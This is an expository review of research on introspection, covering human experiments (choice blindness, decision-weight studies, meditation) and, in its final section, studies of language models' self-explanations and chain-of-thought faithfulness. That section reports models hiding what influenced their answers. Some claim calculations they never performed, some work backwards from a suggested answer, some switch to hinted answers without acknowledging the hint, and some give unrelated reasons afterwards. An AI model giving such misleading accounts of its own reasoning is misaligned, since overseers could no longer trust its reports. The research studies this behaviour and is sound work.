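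Beauvois and Cambon think that memorising changed people's judgements rather than giving them better access to their thinking. The two groups' explanations correlated at 0.85. The impression group's explanations also matched the influences on the memorisers' judgements (0.85) far better than the influences on their own judgements. People who formed an impression tended to see the victim of a car accident as less sensitive to others' problems, while memorisers saw her as more sensitive, as common sense would suggest. The memorisers had apparently put off judging her, then judged her using the same theories that they used to explain their judgements. So people's reports can become more accurate without any improvement in introspection, because their behaviour has moved closer to their beliefs about it.

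### Choice blindness

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues tested whether people would notice that they were explaining a choice they had not made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the experimenter held up pairs of photographs of women's faces, and participants pointed to the one they found more attractive. They then explained their choice with the chosen photograph in front of them. On a few trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph.

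When participants were shown the face they had rejected as if they had chosen it, they noticed the switch only 28 per cent of the time. When they missed it, 13 per cent of their explanations referred to a feature that only the rejected face had. One man said that he had picked the face "because I love blondes", although the woman he had chosen had dark hair. Johansson and colleagues compared these explanations with explanations of real choices on many measures, including pauses, emotion and detail, and found no systematic differences.

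Failing to notice the switch is first of all a failure of memory. To detect it, people had to remember the outcome of their decision, the face they had chosen, rather than their reasons for it. Someone might have known at the time that she liked a woman's smile, then forgotten both the smile and the face. The explanations are better evidence of confabulation. A person who praises the blonde hair of a face she rejected cannot be describing what made her choose the other one. The other 87 per cent of explanations for unnoticed switches are harder to interpret, because a reason such as "she looks friendly" could apply to both faces.

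People's explanations of real and switched choices look alike, which suggests that they may invent some of their ordinary reasons too. This does not show that they invent all of them, because a remembered reason and an invented one could sound the same. More people notice the switch after an interviewer guides them back through the moment of choice, so the results also depend on how people are questioned.

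People can forget that they changed their minds. In a 1973 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their views on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed the issue with a well-prepared confederate, who persuaded most of those in favour to oppose it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned that they could check the answers. The students who had changed sides remembered, on average, opposing busing all along. They could not report what had changed their minds because they did not remember changing them. But the researchers asked only afterwards, so some students may have noticed the change as it happened.

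A clearer case of missing access comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Michael Gazzaniga showed a chicken claw to one such patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene to his right hemisphere. The patient pointed to a chicken with one hand and a snow shovel with the other. When asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had no information about the snow, so memory could not have been the only problem. But such surgery is rare, and the result does not show how often people with intact brains give mistaken reasons in this way.

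### A hundred choices and a model for each person

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt to measure how well people know how they make decisions. Older studies of this kind assumed that everyone weighs all the relevant information. Morris and colleagues allowed for shortcuts, and found that only 40 per cent of participants weighed all of it.

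In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between two options. A table showed nine attributes of each option. The options were imaginary homes to rent in two studies and real films in the third. Homes varied in features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and films in features such as the quality of the plot and dialogue. People who chose between films also had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. Everyone had to wait at least seven seconds before each choice. The instructions told participants to pay attention to how they chose, but did not mention that they would have to report it.

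Someone who uses the full method gives each option a value:

value = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

Here *a* is the option's score on an attribute, and *w* is the weight the person gives that attribute. The person then tends to choose the option with the higher value. As a shortcut, people can use a single attribute or give equal weight to every attribute that matters to them. With any of these three weightings, they can also ignore the size of a difference and consider only which option is better on each attribute, which makes six methods in total.

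Different methods can lead to different choices. Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.2, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.6 and 1. By the full method, A is worth 0.695 and B 0.65, so she chooses A. If she gave both attributes a weight of 1, A would be worth 1 and B 1.6, so she would choose B. Morris and colleagues fitted models of the six methods to each person's choices to find which method and weights explained them best. They also tested the procedure on simulated decision-makers whose methods and weights they knew, and it recovered them correctly.

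After making their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and how well a description of each shortcut matched what they had done. In two further studies, each observer saw all of one earlier participant's choices and answered the same questions about that person. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy. The five studies included 1,144 people in all.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
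|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers' average correlation | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| People who named the right method (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which made their weights easy to report, but the others reported theirs nearly as accurately. Participants were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely than observers to name the right method, although most still named the wrong one.

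Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. They were almost exactly right about how many people would name the correct method. For the weights, however, they expected a correlation of 0.44 on average, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Experts may therefore underestimate people's knowledge of their decisions in this setting. Laypeople may overestimate it in another, since Kozuch and Nichols had found that students tended to think people in the pill experiment would know they had blamed the pill.

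### Where the advantage over observers comes from

Participants knew things about themselves that the observers did not. A woman who has always hated small homes can predict that size will matter to her before she sees any of the pairs. If she then reports a high weight for size, she may be stating a long-standing preference rather than something she noticed while choosing. Morris and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person they were judging in age, background and other traits. But strangers of the same age and background can want very different homes, so the result for similar observers does not rule out personal preferences as an explanation.

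In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson suggested a better control, in which people are asked for their weights before they make any choices. If the later reports were no more accurate than these predictions, people could have produced them without observing their own decisions. Morris and colleagues asked only afterwards, but they propose another test. Researchers would change how people choose in a way that people could not predict, for instance with subtle visual cues, and see whether their reports change to match.

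Participants may also have adopted a deliberate rule, such as "take the bigger home", which would be sensible given a hundred similar choices and instructions to pay attention. They would then know the rule as they know any other intention. This knowledge is private, but it doesn't require observing the steps that carry out the rule. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have encouraged such simple strategies, but point out that people with more complex strategies were accurate too.

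### Why the two sets of results differ

Nisbett and Wilson's results are compatible with those of Morris and colleagues, because their experiments asked people about different kinds of causes. The shoppers had no reason to think that position mattered, and Maier disguised his hint as an accident. The people choosing homes saw every relevant attribute in a labelled table. Morris and colleagues randomized the order of the two homes and did not ask whether being first made a home more attractive. If it did, participants might have been as unaware of that effect as the shoppers were of the effect of position.

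The two research teams also measured the true causes differently. Nisbett and Wilson compared groups, which can show that position influenced some shoppers but not which ones. The other team modeled each person's hundred choices, so it could compare the model with that person's own report, but the model can detect only the influences and methods that the researchers built into it.

Both studies tested whether people know what influenced a result. Morris and colleagues also tested whether people know what procedure they used, but only at the level of broad strategies, and people reported these much less reliably than the weights they gave to different considerations. A reasonable conclusion is that people often know which of the considerations in front of them mattered, but are poor at detecting influences they would not regard as reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,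 most psychologists and philosophers now accept that people have some advantage in explaining their own behaviour, but a smaller one than laypeople assume.

None of these experiments tests whether people can observe a mental step lasting 10 to 100 milliseconds. Each choice between homes took at least seven seconds, and each weight people reported summarised a hundred choices. People could report a weight correctly without noticing how they read any one number in the table, or how their brains turned two sets of numbers into a preference. Morris and colleagues doubt that people could say which of two standard models describes how evidence for each option builds up in the brain. The failures do not depend on speed either. Maier's participants had up to 45 seconds to notice how the swinging cord had helped them, and most never mentioned it.

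## Training, guided interviews and meditation

Almost all the participants in the experiments described so far were untrained. Musicians learn to hear notes in a chord that other listeners miss, and practice might similarly help people notice mental steps that usually escape them. The founders of experimental psychology hoped so, and they trained observers extensively in their laboratories.

### The first trained observers

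According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wundt reportedly dismissed introspective reports from anyone with fewer than 50,000 practice trials. Edward Titchener, a leading introspective psychologist in the United States, wrote a 1,600-page training manual.

Oswald Külpe and his colleagues at the University of Würzburg tried to make self-observation easier by dividing each task into periods. In experiments that Henry Watt published in 1905, people saw a word and carried out a simple task that took about a second, such as naming a category the word belonged to. Each time, they reported on only one of four periods: preparing for the task, seeing the word, searching for an answer or giving it. This left them less to remember, and Watt could combine reports from many trials into an account of the whole task.

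People often had little to say about the search for an answer, which should have been the most revealing period. Once they understood the task, the answer usually just came to them. Ericsson and Simon's theory would predict this, because on their account simple recall puts only its result into short-term memory.

The Würzburg observers also reported thoughts that involved no images or sensations, while Titchener's observers usually found at least faint ones. Introspection could not settle this dispute, because each side could say that the other's observers had overlooked something or had been badly trained. Training may have made the disagreement worse if observers learned to describe their experience in the terms their own laboratory preferred. Early psychologists agreed more on questions such as how faint a stimulus people can perceive, where they could control the stimulus and compare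 it with the report.

### Internal inattentional blindness

Morris suggests that people miss some mental events as they miss the gorilla. This hypothesis, which he calls internal inattentional blindness, has revived the idea of training. It applies to events that are taking place, such as a memory coming to mind, and not to stored knowledge that the brain isn't using.

Many therapists assume that training can improve introspection. In cognitive behavioural therapy, patients learn to notice "automatic thoughts", quick judgements that affect their mood but that they were barely aware of. Patients and meditators often say they have become better at noticing what goes on in their minds. Morris points out that they could be wrong, and that hardly anyone has checked such claims against objective measurements. Some clinical researchers think therapy gives people useful stories about their minds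 that need not be true.

Morris thinks that even with attention, people will probably never become aware of how the brain computes depth from what the eyes see. Someone who rotates an imagined object may know she is doing so, but is unlikely to discover which geometric calculation her brain uses. He is more hopeful that attention can reveal the larger steps in judging, deciding and forming beliefs.

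Even these may be difficult to observe. People can see the gorilla as soon as someone tells them to look for it, but Morris gives several reasons why an instruction to look inward may not be enough:

- The events can last only tenths or hundredths of a second, and people have no practice in attending to anything so brief in their own minds.
- They are probably fainter than things people see and hear, as an imagined face is fainter than a real one.
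- People have to attend to the task at the same time. Learning to read stories while writing down dictated words can take 30 hours of practice, and dividing attention between a task and one's own mind may be just as hard.
- People tend to slip from describing what happened into explaining or justifying it, and may not want to know what really moved them.

The first of these is the most serious for very fast steps. Shifting attention takes time, so a person would have to be attending to the right place before a 50-millisecond step began, or rely on a trace of it afterwards. Training might help her direct her attention, but it could not create a trace if the step left none.

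### How to test for better access

Morris proposes a three-part test. Researchers first get people to attend to a process, by pointing it out or by training their attention in general. They then check whether people's reports match the objective evidence better than before. If so, they have to show that people have not simply become better at guessing.

Morris's main example is the mere exposure effect. People come to like things they have seen repeatedly, but usually deny that familiarity has influenced them. A person who had read about the effect could report it correctly without noticing anything in her own mind. But the effect disappears if an item's showings all come one after another, which few people would guess. If people learned through training to report an influence of familiarity when there was one and deny it when there wasn't, they would probably not be guessing. Morris also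 suggests giving observers the same training and as much information as possible about one participant each, perhaps including a video. The participants' reports should then improve more than the observers' answers.

The task in which Morris and colleagues had people choose between homes could serve as another measure. Most untrained people named the wrong method when asked how they had chosen, so training has much room to improve those reports. It could improve their reports of how much each feature mattered only a little, because those were already accurate.

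Researchers would also have to check that the training had not changed the process, as memorising details seems to have done in Beauvois and Cambon's experiment. Someone who expects to report how she chooses may start choosing in a way that is easier to report.

### Guided interviews

The experiment that comes closest to showing that guidance improves reports uses choice blindness, in which people explain a choice they did not make. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues asked 30 management and engineering students to choose the more attractive of two faces in each of 15 trials. In three of these trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other. After two of the swaps, the student looked at the photograph and said why they had chosen it. After the other swap, the photograph stayed face down while the experimenter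 interviewed the student about the choice for 17 to 45 minutes.

The interviewer first brought the student back to the moment of choosing, for instance by suggesting that they hear the question again and see the two faces as they had first appeared. The interviewer then asked what had happened next and how, in increasing detail, without suggesting an answer. The interviewer was not allowed to ask "why", because that question prompts people to justify themselves. The student turned the photograph over only at the end.

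| What students noticed | After an interview (25 swaps) | Without an interview (48 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the swap on seeing the photograph | 8 | 5 |
| Said at the end that a photograph had seemed odd, and clearly identified it | 9 | 4 |
| Gave weaker signs of having noticed | 3 | 7 |
| Did not notice | 5 | 32 |

In all, students detected 80 per cent of the swaps after an interview and 33 per cent without one, even though the interview made them wait much longer to see the swapped photograph.

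Petitmengin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the interviewer's repeated requests to recall the faces and the moment of choice. This is plausible, but if so, the result mainly shows that students better remembered which face they had chosen, not what had led them to prefer it.

Timing also weakens the comparison. Without an interview, students turned the photograph over at once and described it while looking at the wrong face, which may have interfered with their memory of the right one. With an interview, they recalled the original faces before seeing the swapped one. A few seconds of recall with the photograph face down might have worked nearly as well as half an hour of questions. The interviewer also knew which photographs had been swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues say that recordings confirm the interviewer gave no hints about the faces, but the interviewer could have conveyed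 in other ways that something was wrong.

The interviews produced much richer descriptions, averaging about 2,900 words compared with 208. Some students said they had gone back and forth between the two faces, and others that they had mentally laid one over the other like tracing paper. Some had imagined meeting the person. The descriptions bore some relation to what happened. Students who described their choice as immediate had taken 1.2 seconds on average, and those who described it as difficult had taken 4.5. In every undetected swap that the researchers could classify, the student had said they chose by the feeling a face gave them, whereas students who noticed the swap had usually described comparing features. They gave these descriptions before they saw the swapped photograph, so the descriptions may contain real information about how they chose. But there were only a few undetected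 swaps, and a student who remembered a face well might both describe its features and notice that it had changed.

One student talked for over 17 minutes about a choice that had taken him two seconds. He said he had looked at one woman's hair and forehead, then her eyes and jaw. He also remembered thinking that the second face would have to offer something to compete with the first. When the interviewer asked how this thought had come to him, he called it "mostly a reflex". Researchers could check his account of where he looked by recording eye movements, as Petitmengin and colleagues suggest, but he did not describe the process that produced the thought.

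Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, concede that individual reports may be flawed if taken as complete, objective accounts of a person's cognitive processes. Guided interviews might be more convincing when they lead to a measurable result. Morris mentions people with epilepsy who said after such interviews that they could better recognise and predict their seizures. If they recorded each prediction in advance, researchers could compare it with the time of the seizure.

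### Did people notice the swap but keep quiet?

Interviews could also make people more willing to report swaps they would have noticed anyway. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people notice swaps without reporting them. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer and reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which photographs had been swapped, people identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported. Some said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others said they took the swaps for part of the experiment. People's pupils widened more when they saw a swapped photograph than when they saw the one they had chosen, whether or not they reported the swap.

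A second experiment used black-and-white faces, as Petitmengin and colleagues had done, and people later identified only 20 of 68 unreported swaps. Noticing a swap but not reporting it therefore explains less of the blindness to faces. It is also unlikely to explain the whole effect of the interviews, because all the students were asked about the swaps at the end. Still, a student who had spent half an hour remembering a face may have felt surer of her memory and more willing to contradict the experimenter.

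Warning people seems to help less than the interviews did. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports that warnings led eyewitnesses to detect swaps earlier but not more often. If the same is true when people choose which face is more attractive, the interviews helped more by aiding recall than by raising suspicion.

### Sampling experience with a beeper

Interviewers can also ask about moments that people did not know they would have to describe. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper that sounds at long, unpredictable intervals as they go about their day. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer later helps them describe it. Because the beep surprises them, they don't have to stop themselves from introspecting beforehand, as people had to in older laboratory experiments.

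In *Describing Inner Experience?*, Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel (2007) applied the method to a young woman they call Melanie and argued over how far to believe her. They discussed, for example, a moment when she was unpacking a chair in her living room. Hurlburt thinks people can learn to describe such moments largely faithfully if an interviewer helps them put aside their assumptions. Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, doubts that people reliably know even their current experience, and careful questioning cannot remove that doubt if there is nothing to compare the answers with. Someone who becomes more fluent and consistent over many interviews may be observing better, or may have learned what sort of description the interviewer wants.

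Morris cites a few studies in which trained people's reports, for example of inner speech, corresponded better with their brain activity. These studies are promising because brain activity provides an independent check on the reports. But inner speech is slow and already in words. A beeper prompts a person to report what she was experiencing when it sounded, which may be an image or a sentence, and gives her no way to separate the fast steps that produced it.

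### Attitudes and confidence

Morris discusses two other studies that trained or directed people more briefly. In one, Hahn and colleagues asked people to attend to their implicit attitudes, which are evaluations that can affect behaviour without the person endorsing them. Psychologists often measure these with a sorting task in which people respond faster when the pairings match their associations. People who had attended to their attitudes could predict their results on this task accurately, and the experience made them more willing to admit to bias.

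Participants may have noticed a flash of unease when they thought of a particular group and used it to predict their test results. That would be real access to a feeling, which is a product of automatic cognition, but not to the rapid associations that made them respond faster on some trials than on others. They might also have relied on knowing which prejudices are common in their society. Morris says that studies of this kind have not specifically separated attention from better inference.

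In an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, people made difficult visual judgements, rated their confidence and received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Their ratings became more accurate, and the improvement carried over to a memory task. However, when Martin Rouy and colleagues repeated the experiment with rewards in every session and more consistent instructions, they found moderate evidence that the training had no effect. The original participants may have learned to use the rating scale in the way the rewards encouraged. Like the bets in Peters and Lau's experiment, even a real improvement would not require access to the process that produced the judgements. People can learn to base their confidence on clues such as how long they hesitated.

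### What meditators have shown

Meditation is the most intensive form of attention training that many people undertake, and some traditions teach practitioners to observe thoughts as they arise. Benjamin Baird and colleagues randomly assigned people to two weeks of meditation or a comparison class. The meditators' confidence became a better guide to their accuracy in a memory task, but not in a visual one. Because assignment was random, the meditation course probably caused the improvement, but the result shows only that people became better at judging their answers.

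Kieran Fox and colleagues asked meditators with between 1 and 15,000 hours of experience how much sensation they felt in 20 parts of the body. The more experienced meditators' answers agreed better with measurements of touch sensitivity, but those measurements were averages from earlier research on other people. Anyone who knew that fingertips are more sensitive than backs could have done well without attending to their own body, so the study needed a comparison group who answered from general knowledge. People who choose to meditate for thousands of hours may also have differed from others before they started.

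Studies of timing have mostly tested perception of the outside world. In 1984, Daniel Brown and colleagues tested people before and after a three-month retreat where they meditated for 16 hours a day. After the retreat, the meditators could detect shorter flashes of light and needed a shorter gap to tell two flashes apart. The retreat's staff, who served as a control group, did not improve.

Peter Lush and colleagues asked people to press a button whenever they liked and to report, using a fast-moving clock, when they had first intended to press it. Meditators gave earlier times than people who did not meditate. The meditators may have noticed their intentions sooner, or they may have counted an earlier, vaguer urge as an intention because meditation had taught them to look for one. Without an independent measure of when the intention began, we cannot tell whether the earlier times were more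 accurate.

### Claims to notice very fast thoughts

Some experienced meditators report noticing much finer detail. The American meditation teacher Daniel Ingram, for example, writes of perceiving ten or more separate sensations a second. Writers in the rationality community, an online movement aimed at better reasoning, have published exercises for noticing thoughts that last less than a second. In one type of exercise, the reader works on a small puzzle, stops when an idea arrives, and tries to reconstruct the brief thoughts that led to it.

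These accounts are best treated as case reports. They describe what particular people say happened to them after practice, and can suggest what to look for. The people who write them have usually practised a lot and expect it to work, and those who noticed nothing are less likely to publish. A meditator who feels ten pulses a second may be perceiving ten events, or one continuous sensation that seems to flicker. Someone who reconstructs how they reached an idea may be remembering the steps or working out plausible ones from the answer. The exercises may also encourage people to think in smaller, more deliberate steps, which they could then report correctly without having learned anything about their usual fast thinking.

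Several experiments described earlier could be adapted to test such claims. One of them could check whether meditators notice the pause that most people leave out of their time estimates when two tasks overlap and the sound comes first. Someone who can follow ten mental events a second should notice it, because it often lasts long enough for three. If people who claim this ability and have never heard of the effect missed the pause, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Noticing it would be weaker evidence for the claim, because people who only watched replays of the trials also reproduced the delay.

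Typing would allow a test at a finer scale, using software that secretly corrects errors, as in Logan and Crump's experiment. Researchers could train typists for several weeks to attend to the feel of their keystrokes, then ask them which words they had mistyped and at which letter. Observers would answer the same questions from the screen and the recorded pauses between keys. Attending to the hands can disrupt skilled typing, so the results would be informative only if the trained typists still typed at their normal speed. If they did better than the observers, this would show access to individual actions about a tenth of a second apart, though the typists might be feeling their fingers rather than observing the commands that moved them.

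Researchers could test access to a mental step that involves no movement people can feel by using the barely visible cues with which Reyes and Sackur guided attention during visual search. They would randomly assign participants to noticing exercises or to an equal amount of ordinary search practice, and show the cue on half of the trials. After each trial, participants would say whether something had drawn their attention towards the target before they began to search. Observers would try to identify the cued trials from the same displays and response times, without seeing the cues. If the exercises work, the people who did them should identify the cued trials better than both the observers and the people who only practised searching, even among searches that took equally long and felt equally easy.

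## Language models' explanations and predictions of their own behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared a model's explanation of a sum with a record of how the network had computed it. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. But Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the network had computed the sum quite differently.

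### How the model adds 36 and 59

The researchers searched the activations for features, which are patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced how these features affected one another on the way to the answer. Two groups of features worked on the sum in parallel:

- One group estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
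- The other group found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated what amounts to an entry in a memorised addition table, which led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together the two results pointed to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The same table entry also helps the model complete some citations, because adding a journal's volume number to the year before its first volume gives the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which confirmed that the entry affects the model's output.

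Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating the many explanations in its training text, in which people typically carry the 1. But no text shows a neural network how to add two numbers in a single forward pass. Training strengthened whatever internal calculations gave correct answers, and nothing in training required the model's explanations to match those calculations.

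Someone who knew nothing about the network would also have guessed that the model carried the 1, so the explanation shows no sign of privileged access. It resembles the answers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, where participants and observers seemed to rely on the same general beliefs.

One sum is limited evidence, though, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts. The model may also have treated the question as a request to justify the answer, which is what a teacher would usually mean by it. And the wrong explanation doesn't prove that the model had no access to the right one, because later passes can use stored results from the pass that computed the sum.

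### What a chain of thought leaves out

A model can also work in steps, writing each intermediate result in its chain of thought. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

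Anthropic compared a model's written reasoning with its internal features and found both faithful and unfaithful reasoning. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the features, which included one for the square root of 64. When the model needed the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, although the researchers found no trace of one. If the prompt suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

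Tracing features takes hours of work even for a prompt of a few dozen words, so most researchers use a quicker test. They give a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that biased prompts could change models' answers without the models mentioning the bias in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent of the time.

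In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 models that have publicly available weights or come from similar model families. The models answered 498 questions with each of six kinds of hint, and switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hint more often.

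These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the main results, Young had another language model judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale words, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. This method gave an overall figure of 82.6 per cent.

| Hint | Reasoning judged to depend on it | Word search, then panel |
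|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The difference was largest for the professor's opinion. Models nearly always mentioned it, but the judge thought they had relied on it in only about half of the cases. A model can write that a professor favours answer C, then argue for C without acknowledging that the opinion influenced it.

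Results from different years are also hard to compare. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice the earlier one, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. Some answers might also have switched without the hint's influence, since any change to a prompt can alter a model's response. The same problem arose with Nisbett and Wilson's word pairs.

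People who see only a model's final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. Young describes this as suppression, but a model may leave the hint out because short answers to multiple-choice questions rarely explain the choice.

### Cues from outside the user's message

The hints in these tests are usually conspicuous. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested more realistic influences on 15 models. The researchers gave the models information about a person's views, such as whether the person was liberal or conservative, and then a task where those views might matter. Some prompts summarised these views, while others contained emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer them. The information came in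 the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is a request a model makes to other software.

The researchers counted an influence as disclosed only if the chain of thought contained an explicit decision to adapt the answer to the person's views. All 15 models disclosed less when they had to infer the views than when they had a summary of them, and less when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. Although the wording was identical in both sources, disclosure rates differed by 8 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model.

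In a separate test, 11 of the models identified the person's side more than 80 per cent of the time, so failure to understand the emails and notes does not seem to be the main reason. Instructing the models to say how each source had shaped the answer did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in undisclosed influence between user messages and tool results in seven models, but in four of those mainly by increasing undisclosed influence from user messages.

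In some of the apparent failures, the model may have had no influence to disclose because its answer agreed with the person's view by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without the information, but a model that hedged at first may still choose the person's side by chance. The difference between user messages and tool results is stronger evidence than the individual rates, because coincidence doesn't obviously explain it.

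None of these experiments includes an outside observer. Someone who saw both the hint and the changed answer could guess that the hint had caused the change, so a model that mentions the hint may only be describing its prompt. A model may also have information about a hint's influence without mentioning it. The tests therefore show whether a chain of thought is a complete record of what influenced an answer, but they provide little evidence about introspective access.

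### Explanations after the answer

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Without interference, the lists included an expected item, in this case Albert Einstein, more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the chain of thought giving a reason to leave Einstein out, and let the model continue. The reason was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (the use of his name by pseudoscientific groups).

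The insertions usually worked, which shows that a chain of thought can affect the answer. Afterwards the researchers asked the model why the item was missing. They counted a reply as disclosure if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | List still included the item (extreme / plausible reason) | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
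| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% | 14% |

The other replies usually gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting the list to represent a variety of fields. These replies resemble the explanations people gave in the choice-blindness experiments.

Some of the disclosure rates may be too low. The paper describes asking the follow-up question in all 30,000 altered runs, which would include runs where the item was still on the list and there was nothing to explain. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44 per cent of its lists when the reason was plausible. If every disclosure came from the other 56 per cent, the true rate would be about 63 per cent instead of 35. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only from 5 to 7 per cent.

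Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible reasons four times as often as extreme ones, although the researchers had inserted both in the same place. A general inability to report on earlier reasoning would not explain this difference. The model may have learned to avoid repeating hateful statements, or to avoid presenting them as its own. Hao and colleagues also found that activation patterns associated with deception and flattery were strong during unrelated explanations. This is a correlation, however, and such patterns might also appear when a model produces a tactful reply.

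### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

Predictions of behaviour allow a more direct comparison with outside observers. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict features of its own responses to prompts, such as whether it would agree with a user just to please them. They trained a second model to make the same predictions, using records of the first model's behaviour. This was a demanding control because the second model did not have to rely on general knowledge about language models, but the first model still predicted its own behaviour better.

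The result is good evidence of privileged access, at least on the simple tasks where it appeared. Binder and colleagues did not get the same result on more complex tasks. A model could also succeed without knowing how it produces its responses. It might begin to compute the response it would give, then report a feature of that response, which would give it an advantage over other models in predicting its behaviour.

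In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues looked for a similar advantage in judgements about language and did not find one. Researchers can compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, and they can also ask it which sentence is grammatical. If the answers rely on introspection, they should match the model's own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), the apparent advantage was largely due to similarity between models. A model resembles itself more than it resembles others, so its answers can match its own probabilities best without introspection.

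The two results are compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and used a different kind of task from Song's. Training may have created an ability that Song's models lacked, or models may have access to some features of their behaviour but not to their knowledge of grammar.

In a second 2025 paper, Song and colleagues argued that a causal connection between a state and a report of it isn't enough for introspection. They discussed a test in which a model infers its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software selects tokens. A high temperature can make the model's text erratic, and the model can read that text and correctly infer that the setting was high. The setting has then caused the report, but another model could infer the same thing from the same text.

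*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions of themselves with other models' predictions of them on several tasks. In one, a model predicted the word at a given position in its response, from first to tenth, without writing the response. In another, it predicted how it would decide an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If self-prediction gave no advantage, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

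This is weaker evidence than Binder's because the other models had not been trained on the behaviour they were predicting. When GPT-5.2 predicted its eventual decisions on the ethical dilemmas, its predictions were closer to the decisions it made after reasoning than its immediate decisions were. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that it had access to its future behaviour. However, in a different model they found that asking for a prediction spread attention over more of the dilemma, and they suggest that this leads to a more careful analysis. Asking GPT-5.2 for a prediction may therefore have improved its decision and brought it closer to the later one without any self-knowledge.

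### The missing outside observer

A 2026 survey of about 20 posts on one online forum complained that none of the experiments on language-model introspection had measured how well an outside observer would have done. This is a fair criticism of experiments that rely on accuracy alone, but not of the whole field. Binder and colleagues included an outside observer in 2024, and Song's and Naphade's teams also compared models with one another. This comparison matters less when researchers plant a state that leaves no trace in the visible text, as concept-injection experiments try to do.

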